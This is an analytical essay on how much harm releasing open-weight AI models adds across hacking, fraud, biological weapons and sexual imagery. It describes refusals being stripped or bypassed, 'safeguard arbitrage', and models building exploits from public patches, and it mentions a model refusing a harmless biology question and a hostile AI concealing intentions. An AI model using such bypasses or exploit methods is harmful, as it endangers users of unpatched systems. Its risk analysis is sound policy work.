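Some of the failures had nothing to do with manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. For the task of assembling DNA, the original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the main difficulty.

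Many of the 56 had requested several materials, though, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that, in their last attempt, only 29 people had used materials and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 41 per cent succeeded in the hands-on step. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful, so this figure is probably too high for the average novice. Even so, models had often given wrong advice on what was purely a computing problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better.

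The physical skills may also be easier to learn than people assume. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, and a full procedure in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years, but they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. In Active Site's eight-week trial, 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, which is a reason for caution about these claims. However, eight weeks is at the short end of the range that Jia and colleagues give, and someone planning an attack could practise for longer.

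Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected more from the models. Before the results came out, they predicted that 27 per cent of people with models would finish the core tasks, and 12 per cent of people without. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. In the earlier calculation this would double *p*, the monthly chance of a catastrophe. They presumably expect *p* to rise less than the uplift because lack of skill is only one of the things that stop people from attempting such an attack.

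### What open-weight models add in biology

Active Site's trial used only closed models, but open ones have since caught up with some of them. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable overall as GPT-5, which the novices in the trial could use for the last two weeks. If the two models are also similar in biology, anyone can now download roughly what the novices had, and more recent open models may avoid some of the mistakes that held the novices back.

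There is little direct evidence on whether an outdated model can still do harm. OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss performed worse than o3 on average, although Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might eventually reach the level OpenAI calls High. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not grade accuracy, so these results don't show how useful the answers would have been.

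A model's willingness to answer still matters a great deal, because someone with a harmful purpose can choose whichever adequate model refuses least. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 542 questions by 15 specialists. Models should refuse 398 of these for general users and answer the other 144, which are harmless. The paper reports that some models freely give out high-risk information, while others refuse harmless scientific questions. It warns of "safeguard arbitrage", in which people combine answers from models that refuse different things. An older open model can therefore be more useful to an attacker than a more capable closed one.

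The same thing happens to people with legitimate questions. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes putting a harmless question about processing clinical samples to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The molecular biologist who wrote the question marked Opus 5 at 75 per cent and gave 85 per cent to both a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 at its highest setting. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. A test with one question and one marker can't establish which model knows more biology, but it does show that a closed model's extra ability is of little use to someone it refuses.

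Companies that run closed models can see what people ask. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that raised concerns about biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the scientists. The trials tested novices, but trained people need less help, and an open model could give it to them without anyone noticing.

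Leaving dangerous material out of the training data would be a more lasting precaution than training a model to refuse, since users can remove refusals in the first week after release. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) notes that such filtering has sometimes worked for language models, even after people tried to train the knowledge back in. If it holds up, it protects an open model for as long as the model is in use.

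### Comparing the rates

The illustrative rates below show how differently a model could age in each of the four cases, assuming a substitute takes six months to arrive on average.

| Misuse | What reduces the harm | Assumed pace | Monthly harm left after two years | Harm added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Owners fix their systems | 80% of the harm over 1 month, 20% never | 20% | 1.9*h* |
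| Fraud | People and companies change their habits | 2 years | 37% | 4.8*h* |
| Biological weapons | Vaccines, monitoring, checks on DNA orders | 5 years | 67% | 5.5*h* |
| Sexual images | Laws, removal by platforms | No dependable decline | 100% | 6*h* |

The added harm is at most 6*h* in every case, because the harm would have happened anyway after an average wait of six months. The cases differ more in what remains after two years. For biological weapons, where *h* reflects a small chance of enormous damage, a slow decline can still matter more than everything else in the table.

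### How a released model improves as it ages

The discussion so far has assumed that a model keeps the abilities it had on release day, but people can also make an old model more capable. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as giving a finished model a web browser, splitting its work into steps, and having it produce many answers and choose the best. It measured each improvement by how much computing the original training would have needed to achieve the same result. For most techniques this was more than five times as much as was actually used, and for some it was more than 20 times, while further training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original. At the sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency used earlier, a fivefold improvement is worth about 11 months of progress. Developers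 now build many of these techniques into their models before release, so outsiders may have less left to add.

The step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made through post-training alone, shows that a great deal can still be left. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face gives the company's own results on three tests of hacking:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
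| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym (building attacks), 2 hours a task | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours a task | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |

GLM-5.2 was already good at finding flaws, so post-training improved that skill only modestly. But it more than doubled the model's score on ExploitBench and more than tripled the number of attacks the model built in ExploitGym. Z.ai wrote that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it did more of this training. If Z.ai, which made GLM-5.2, did not foresee the improvement, an outside tester could hardly have foreseen it on release day.

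Z.ai describes the tools it used to test GLM-5.3 but doesn't always describe those used for GLM-5.2, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap between their scores. They probably don't explain most of the gap on ExploitBench, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent when CAISI tested it, which is similar to the score Z.ai reported.

In ExploitGym, GLM-5.2 built about a third more attacks in six hours than in two, which shows how much more computing can help a model whose weights stay the same. But it still built far fewer in six hours than GLM-5.3 did in two. An old model's results are therefore likely to improve gradually as computing gets cheaper, whereas a better training method can improve them abruptly. Toner says preparation could fail if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

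Outsiders routinely modify published models, often just to make them cheaper to run. GLM-5.3's download page lists 37 compressed versions and three that people have trained further. An old open model can also help someone attack a newer closed one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may use open models to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because their providers monitor them.

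In biology, better tools could eventually remove some of the physical difficulty. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test, using harmless organisms, of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. If people could one day easily rent automated laboratories, a model that can now only give advice might also direct the equipment. Laboratory owners could still check who was renting and what they were making.

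These improvements work against δ in the earlier calculation. Let them raise the monthly harm at a rate γ (gamma), and suppose that they would work equally well on a substitute. Then

added harm = *h* / (λ + δ − γ)

as long as λ + δ is larger than γ. Take defences that mature over 12 months and an average wait of six months for a substitute. If improvements alone would double the monthly harm in about 17 months, γ is 1/24, and the release adds 4.8*h* instead of 4*h*. The total harm after the release doubles, from 12*h* to 24*h*. And if improvements outpaced defences, the model would become more harmful every month.

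### Whether newer models can protect people from older ones

Toner gives two examples of how defenders with newer models might hold off attackers with older ones. Defenders might use a GPT-6-level model to stop hackers who have GPT-5, or use Claude 5's knowledge of biology to develop vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4. She considers this only one part of preparing for the spread of dangerous abilities.

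Using leading models to find and fix flaws works best for software that one company controls and can update quickly. Google, for example, can use a leading model to search Chrome for flaws, then send users the fixes within days. An older model that later searches the same code will find far fewer flaws, and the fixes also protect against human attackers.

Finding flaws first helps defenders less if owners install the fixes slowly. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw six months before open models can. If owners take two months on average to install the fix, and each remaining owner has the same chance of installing it each day, about 5 per cent are still exposed when the open models catch up. If they take 12 months on average, about 61 per cent are.

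Cost is another obstacle, because owners have to check everything they run. In AISI's narrow hacking tests, Opus 4.6 cost about two and a half times as much per task as GLM-5.2, which performed about as well. A bank would hardly notice the difference, but a small charity may have no staff to run either model or act on the results.

Defenders do not always use the newest models either. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face fended off the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models that were probably less capable than the attacking ones.

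A newer model can do very little about sexual images made with an older one. It may help a platform find an image sooner, but by then other people have seen it and some have kept copies.

In biology, a better model could speed up the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Developers had the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. British regulators authorised the first vaccine backed by large trials that December, which was exceptionally fast by past standards, but more than a million people had already died. Designing the vaccine in an afternoon would not have made it available much sooner. A newer model could protect people from a virus made with an older one only if they had used the newer model months or years before the attack.

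## What defenders can do before equal capability is freely available

Defenders gain most from the months when a few companies have a dangerous ability under supervision and nobody can download a model that has it, because to protect people, vaccines must be developed before an outbreak and software fixes installed before an attack. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time for this reason. Toner's adaptation buffer can be longer than the lag because it can begin before any model has the ability.

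### The adaptation buffer

The buffer starts when people can clearly forecast that AI will soon have a particular dangerous ability, and it ends when that ability is widely available. Suppose tests in January show that the next closed models will probably be able to disable a power grid. One of them can do it by April, and an open-weight model matches it in October. The buffer is nine months, three months longer than the lag between the closed and open models.

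Toner proposes lengthening the buffer at both ends. Better forecasts make it start earlier, which is one reason she values trials of how much models help novices in biology. When she wrote, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, so she thought the buffer for that ability had begun. She also favours delaying the buffer's end by having companies keep their most capable models private, with open equivalents following months or years later.

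Toner opposes trying to stop the spread of AI capabilities permanently. Her essay responds to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want governments and companies to track advanced chips, guard model weights and build in safeguards, so that terrorists never get AI that could cause a catastrophe. The cost of any given capability keeps falling, so a permanent ban would have to cover more people every year. Toner expects that a serious attempt would restrict people's freedom and still fail.

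Much of what Toner would do with the time needs no AI. Governments could help the operators of power grids and water systems rework their security, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Against biological threats, they could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and screen DNA orders. Toner calls this a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field. She also accepts that the buffer may be too short, or the work too hard, particularly if several new threats arrive within a few years.

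*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a more systematic way to find such measures. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given ability that has spread to a given extent. An ability causes harm in five stages: someone develops it, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial damage, and wider consequences follow. Withholding a model's weights acts on the spread of an ability, while adaptation acts on the three stages after that.

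In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal secrets. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' contact details (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and limit who can open sensitive files (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are less useful to whoever buys them (remedy). These measures work whichever model wrote the emails, and even if the criminal wrote them without AI.

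The paper compares this with climate policy, where cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world are separate jobs. It also distinguishes preparing for a harm from reacting to one, and the value of a delay depends on whether defenders prepare or react. In the earlier calculation, withholding a model prevented harm only when defences were already improving. Otherwise, it just postponed the harm. A developer who delays a release therefore relies on other people to improve defences during the delay.

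In cybersecurity, defenders have to find flaws and fix them, and users then have to install the fixes. Events in 2026 give some idea of how long each step takes.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme began with about 50 partners (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*) and later grew to roughly 200 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. By late May, participants had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, one of which had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

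Some partners fixed flaws almost as quickly as they found them. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Like Google with Chrome, Mozilla controls the code and can update most users' browsers automatically.

Progress was much slower in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. These projects depend on maintainers, many of them volunteers, to look after the code. Anthropic publishes a running count of its findings and their status. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used this count to argue that Glasswing was failing, because only 217 of almost 38,000 findings were marked "fixed".

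KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked that criticism against Anthropic's dashboard and found it partly unfair. The figure of 217 leaves out flaws that maintainers fixed without replying to Anthropic's report. With those included, the total is 629.

| Anthropic's open-source findings, 2 November 2026 | Number | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 37,966 | 100% |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
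| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 | 1.7% |

Maintainers fixed about 90 flaws a month on average, and at that pace they would need about four years to fix the other 4,458 reported flaws. This projection is crude, since many reports are recent and some describe flaws that maintainers will decide not to fix. But even if the work took a fifth of that time, it would still take about twice as long as the 20 weeks between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and Z.ai's publication of the GLM-5.3 weights.

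Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and has not yet had the capacity to report some of the flaws it has confirmed. The model did not cause the delay. Of the findings that outside firms checked, 94.2 per cent were valid by Anthropic's definition, which includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix.

Sending reports faster moves the backlog of unchecked reports to the maintainers. In October Anthropic opened a scanning service to projects that ask for it and, at their request, sent them almost 5,000 unchecked reports. The experience of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, suggests how much work this can create. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours on five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos, and only one turned out to be a vulnerability, which was minor. VulnCheck reports that curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the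 scanning service and confirmed six, all of low severity. The project now handles less serious reports in public because it receives so many.

KIberblick runs a small scanning service that checks each finding before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it has reported. KIberblick has an interest in that comparison, just as VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has an interest in its own. Checking 120 findings carefully is also much easier than checking 38,000. Still, the contrast fits Anthropic's own account of where the bottleneck is.

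Other organisations keep finding the same flaws as Anthropic, which listed two findings as duplicates on 8 September and more than 1,600 by 2 November. This is good news when the other finder was a defender who got the flaw fixed, but it also suggests that attackers with similar tools could find many of the flaws that are still open.

These counts leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products, so the programme has achieved more than the open-source figures show. Some defenders have also moved on from finding flaws to fixing them. Red Hat's Lightwell project had remediated 400 open-source vulnerabilities by early October, according to Poireault (2026) in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. Anthropic widened access to its models that month, but experts still saw repair as the main difficulty, according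 to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

A programme for 200 organisations also leaves out nearly all defenders. Saxe complains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that access restrictions shut defenders out of Anthropic's best model just as attackers gained an open one that was nearly as good and that nobody could monitor. This objection applies most to companies that have capable security staff but were not invited. It applies less to Firefox users, who benefited from Mozilla's access without needing their own.

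### The patch gap

A published fix can put people who have not installed it at greater risk. Anyone who compares the old and new versions of a program can learn where the flaw was and then attack users who still have the old one. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it.

Delays in installing fixes used to matter less because turning a fix into an attack took scarce expertise. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant of 25 flaws exploited after a fix was released, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

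Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, measured how much Anthropic's models had shortened that time, with safeguards switched off. They gave the models 18 recent fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview built eight working attacks without human help, the first in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Anthropic's best publicly available model in the test, Opus 4.8, built two. Mozilla shipped these fixes to users a median of 19 days after publishing the changes.

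Windows was a harder target because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Mythos Preview still built eight attacks from 21 fixes, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Each attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, so an intruder would first need some access to it. Even a company that uses Microsoft's automatic service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 per cent of its machines, and does not force a restart until day 11. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, though it gained full control through fewer of them.

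Anthropic published these results in June, when only Anthropic and its partners had Mythos Preview. By October, anyone could do something similar with a downloaded model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI study in which GLM-5.3 played a hacker with limited skill and money. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers gave the model a Firefox version, a few simple tools and whatever was public on the day that version came out, and it worked without help after an initial instruction.

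For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, GLM-5.3 produced a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. Neither Z.ai nor any other company that hosted the model stopped the researchers, although they had described the task as a security exercise.

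The researchers had some advantages over a real attacker. They spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, so a newcomer's first success would cost more than $1,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so future attacks of this kind should be harder. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not take this as proof that Chrome is safe from better instructions or stronger open models.

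The two studies make it possible to compare the time defenders had with the time attackers need.

| Interval | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open models' lag in hacking ability | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Firefox fix published to fix shipped | 19 days (median of 18 fixes) | Xiao and colleagues |
| Windows fix released to forced restart | 11 days | Xiao and colleagues |
| Mythos Preview's first Firefox attack | Under 1 hour | Xiao and colleagues |
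| GLM-5.3's attack on a Firefox release | 12 to 48 hours | Ament and colleagues |

Defenders get the lag once for each new level of ability, and can use it to clear old flaws. The patch gap comes back with every fix. For a user who installs updates as soon as they arrive,

days exposed = days until the update arrives − days an attacker needs

or zero if the attacker is slower. With a 19-day wait and an attacker who needs a month, nobody is exposed. Once a downloadable model can do the work in two days, the same wait leaves users exposed for 17 days. Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates, which cuts the exposure to about five.

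Mozilla used part of the buffer well, but that still was not enough. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would give attackers less time to study a fix before users receive it. That is difficult for projects that do all their work in public, and AI is also getting better at reading programs whose source code is secret. Weekly browser updates do not help medical devices and industrial controls, which rarely get updates. Finding thousands of flaws and publishing the fixes may even leave those systems worse off, because each fix can point attackers to a flaw the systems still have.

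### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a much shorter head start. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments in the meantime. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports.

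*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the work with partners had already found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. The partners included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies. Axios notes that Z.ai presented the model as a benefit to defenders but acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the weights after release.

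*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the release as following two weeks of evaluation, which would put it on 28 August if counted from the announcement. noze dates it to 25 August, 11 days after the announcement. Z.ai then let anyone have GLM-5.3, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their models most capable of hacking.

Outside testers published their results after the release. On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. On 29 September Fasano and colleagues reported that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded at building attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A month later the security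 company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Two weeks is long enough for a well-prepared company to fix a few urgent flaws in software that it controls, but it is shorter than the 19 days that Mozilla's fixes typically waited just to be shipped. Microsoft releases most fixes on the second Tuesday of the month, and the delay fell between the releases on 11 August and 8 September. A flaw that a partner reported on 14 August would have stayed unpatched until after the weights were public, unless Microsoft treated it as an emergency.

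The earlier calculation gives a similar impression. If defences mature over 12 months and are already improving, a two-week delay reduces the total harm after release from 12*h* to about 11.5*h*. In the example of ten extra break-ins a month, the delay would prevent roughly five.

Anthropic had given defenders most of their time to prepare for this level of hacking ability. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had been using it for 18 weeks when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and Z.ai's delay extended that period by at most about a tenth. The delay may have mattered more to Chinese companies that could not get Mythos Preview. Z.ai meant to use the delay to strengthen safeguards, but Anthropic's results suggest that they improved little, and anyone with the weights could have removed them anyway.

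A longer delay would have helped only people who knew how to use it. Z.ai could have published its test results and given outside testers access to the model on 14 August, so that CAISI's assessment came before the weights were released instead of three weeks after. Defenders could then have spent the two weeks on the systems those tests showed were most at risk.

### The disclosures of October 2026

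There were so many reports of critical flaws in October 2026 that people began calling the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) mentions flaws in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, and a pair of flaws known as PHP2Shell.

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers found two flaws in it during audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers shipped emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but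 SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

The known harm from PHP2Shell was limited to emergency work and disrupted websites, and closed models had helped to find the flaws. The fear about open-weight models was that, once the fixes were public, someone might use a downloaded model to turn those fixes into an attack, as the Epoch AI researchers had done with Firefox.

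The closest thing to a documented attack with open tools came in August, when Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that gives a model tools and a task, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the report does not establish that the attackers used open weights. The suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance in late October is even weaker evidence because, as Lambert points out, the industry had a long history of such thefts before AI could help.

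VulnCheck counted 442 published vulnerabilities that credit Anthropic as the finder, and attackers are known to have used only two of them. VulnCheck concludes that the danger was exaggerated, but a successful head start for defenders would also produce a low rate of attack, since a defender found these flaws first.

Attacks are also hard to trace to an open-weight model, because no company can monitor private copies and victims see the break-in but not what helped to plan it. OpenAI and Anthropic can publish reports on people who misuse their models, but nobody can do the same for GLM-5.3. Known cases will therefore make up a smaller share of actual misuse for open models than for closed ones, though nobody can estimate how much smaller.

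### Would an open Mythos have been manageable?

Lambert, who builds open models, had taken the quiet after August as a sign that people had exaggerated the risk. In a post of 6 October he argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released the Mythos weights in April, the world "would have been more or less fine". He expected that attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he thought had crossed the same capability threshold. Its weights had been public for over a month, with little visible effect.

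Lambert usefully treated the warnings about open models as a prediction that events could prove wrong, and he said what he would count as evidence. After the October disclosures, readers sent his post back to him.

On 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" had been too vague a word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and that some people in AI safety had described the coming instability reasonably. He still saw a large difference between technology companies working extra hard and public infrastructure failing. He thought the Epoch AI study illustrated how many things have to go right for an attacker. For example, a hacker with a working Firefox attack still has to get people to visit the page that carries it.

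Some critics objected that nobody had predicted a true disaster, and Lambert answered with quotations from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster", and Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Wiblin's statement supports Lambert's description better, because "could be severe" is compatible with almost anything that has happened since.

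A more serious problem is that the release of GLM-5.3 in August is a poor guide to what an open release of Mythos in April would have done. Before anyone could download GLM-5.3, Mozilla and about 200 other organisations had spent months using Mythos Preview to repair their software. An attacker with an open Mythos in April would have faced a version of Firefox with hundreds of flaws that Mozilla had fixed by May. The defenders' head start, which Lambert thought unnecessary, may partly explain why September was quiet.

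He could reply by pointing to the record of repairs in open-source projects. If maintainers had fixed about 200 of Anthropic's findings by early September, or even three times as many, most of the known flaws were still there when GLM-5.3 came out, and no disaster followed. Either the remaining flaws are less useful to attackers than their severity ratings suggest, or few attackers had the skill and interest to use them within six weeks. Both explanations are plausible. According to an analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of a set of its findings as critical or high, whereas maintainers put 51.3 per cent in those categories.

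Six weeks is too short to tell which explanation is right. The first would be lasting good news, but the second might hold only until criminals had built the tools and services they need. Saxe predicted in the summer that an underground market would develop for hosting open models for attackers, like those that already exist for malware and stolen passwords.

### Waiting for a warning

Toner wants people to start work as soon as they can forecast a danger. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander doubts that they will and argues that in some cases they don't need to.

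He writes that people resent even small burdens to prevent a disaster that has not happened, but demand drastic action as soon as a smaller one, which he calls a foreshock, has occurred. Campaigning for precautions in advance uses up goodwill and usually fails, so he would save it for dangers where acting after the foreshock would be too late. He thinks a hostile superintelligent AI is one of these dangers because it would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning.

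Alexander expects that if criminals use open models to do billions of dollars of damage through hacking, companies and governments will react long before the internet collapses. He applies the same reasoning, more cautiously, to biological weapons. Most terrorist attempts to use them have killed nobody, and AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. He expects that an AI-assisted attack that killed even two people would lead the government to ban open models. Alexander is neutral about open weights. He thinks they probably cannot last, but that their supporters deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

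He gives the strongest counterargument himself, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. The first attack would then be the catastrophe, with no foreshock before it.

A rough calculation shows when this is likely. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes *D* months, the interval lasts about 9*D* months. If terrorists make *r* attempts a year at random times, the chance that none falls within the interval is

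chance of no warning = e^(−*r* × 9*D*/12)

The figures below are illustrative because nobody has measured how fast AI makes biological attacks more effective. The slower pace uses METR's doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete.

| Attempts | Effectiveness doubles every 3.6 months | Effectiveness doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 58% | 86% |
| One a year | 7% | 47% |

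Alexander replies that AI will probably encourage more and deadlier attempts, which would move the world from the first row of the table to the second. He also expects that hacking alone will have alarmed people by then. The first reply helps his case a great deal if progress is slow but much less if it is fast. The calculation also favors his view because it counts every attempt as a warning, when investigators would have to discover the attempt and work out that AI had helped.

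His second reply depends on whether alarm about one danger leads to protection against another. Hacking had a foreshock of a kind in October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that emergency responders were strained. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working. But the responders were repairing software, which doesn't produce a vaccine or a check on DNA orders.

The plan also assumes that a ban could undo the problem. A government that banned open models after a first attack would stop new releases, but everyone who already had the weights would keep them. That is tolerable if the models in circulation can do only slightly more than the one used in the first attack. If developers had released several stronger models before investigators traced the attack, the ban would come too late to keep those models from attackers.

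## How small added risks accumulate and move elsewhere

Dangerous open models can accumulate even if every developer correctly judges that its own release adds little risk. The earlier calculation takes everyone else's behaviour as given. This is reasonable for a developer making one decision, but the total risk found by adding up many developers' estimates can be badly wrong.

### Five developers with equivalent models

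Suppose that five developers could each publish an equivalent model this month, and that any one release would let criminals break into ten more companies a month. If none of the five published, another equivalent model would appear after six months. As before, assume that several such models do no more harm than one. If all five publish, there are 60 extra break-ins over those six months. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release caused none of them, since the other four would have had the same effect, so the five marginal risks add up to zero.

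A government that could stop all five developers would compare five releases with none and find 60 extra break-ins. This answer and the single developer's are both correct, because only the government can prevent the break-ins. A government that could stop only four developers would prevent none of the break-ins if the fifth released its model.

Developers rarely know what their rivals will do. If each of the other four has an independent chance *q* of publishing, then

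expected break-ins added by one release = 60 × (1 − *q*)⁴

| Chance that each developer publishes | Break-ins one release adds | Chance that at least one of the five publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 | 41% |
| 50% | 4 | 97% |
| 90% | Less than 0.01 | Over 99.9% |

One developer's restraint reduces the risk most when the others are also likely to hold back. Even then, if five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of publishing, there is a 41 per cent chance that the model becomes public. An agreement that binds all five is therefore far more effective than five separate promises to be careful.

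The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects to reasoning about marginal risk. Its author first argued that, with between three and ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter replied with an example in which each developer has an 80 per cent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and only a 10 per cent chance of making it safe. With two developers the chance of disaster is 86.4 per cent, and a third raises it to 89.3 per cent. The author conceded that the third developer adds much less than a third of the risk. But any of the three could count itself as the third and claim to add only 2.9 percentage points.

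The example so far has assumed that extra copies of the same ability do no harm. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions for this to hold for deliberate misuse: bad actors must know about the riskier existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using two models together. The paper describes the first two as doubtful and the third as unlikely to hold. A criminal may know only the most famous model, or own a computer that can run only the smallest one. Someone may also combine models that refuse different questions, as *BioTIER* warned.

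If each of the last four releases in the example attracted enough new users to add half a break-in a month, the monthly total would rise from 10 to 12. Each developer would report an increase of 5 per cent or less, but together the four releases would raise the harm by 20 per cent.

### A limit that rises with every release

Suppose that a rule lets each new open model score up to 5 per cent higher than the best existing one. If every developer uses the full allowance, the permitted score after *n* releases is 1.05^*n* times the original, or 2.08 times after 15 releases. Five developers who each publish three models a year would reach that level in one year, while a single developer at the same pace would take five.

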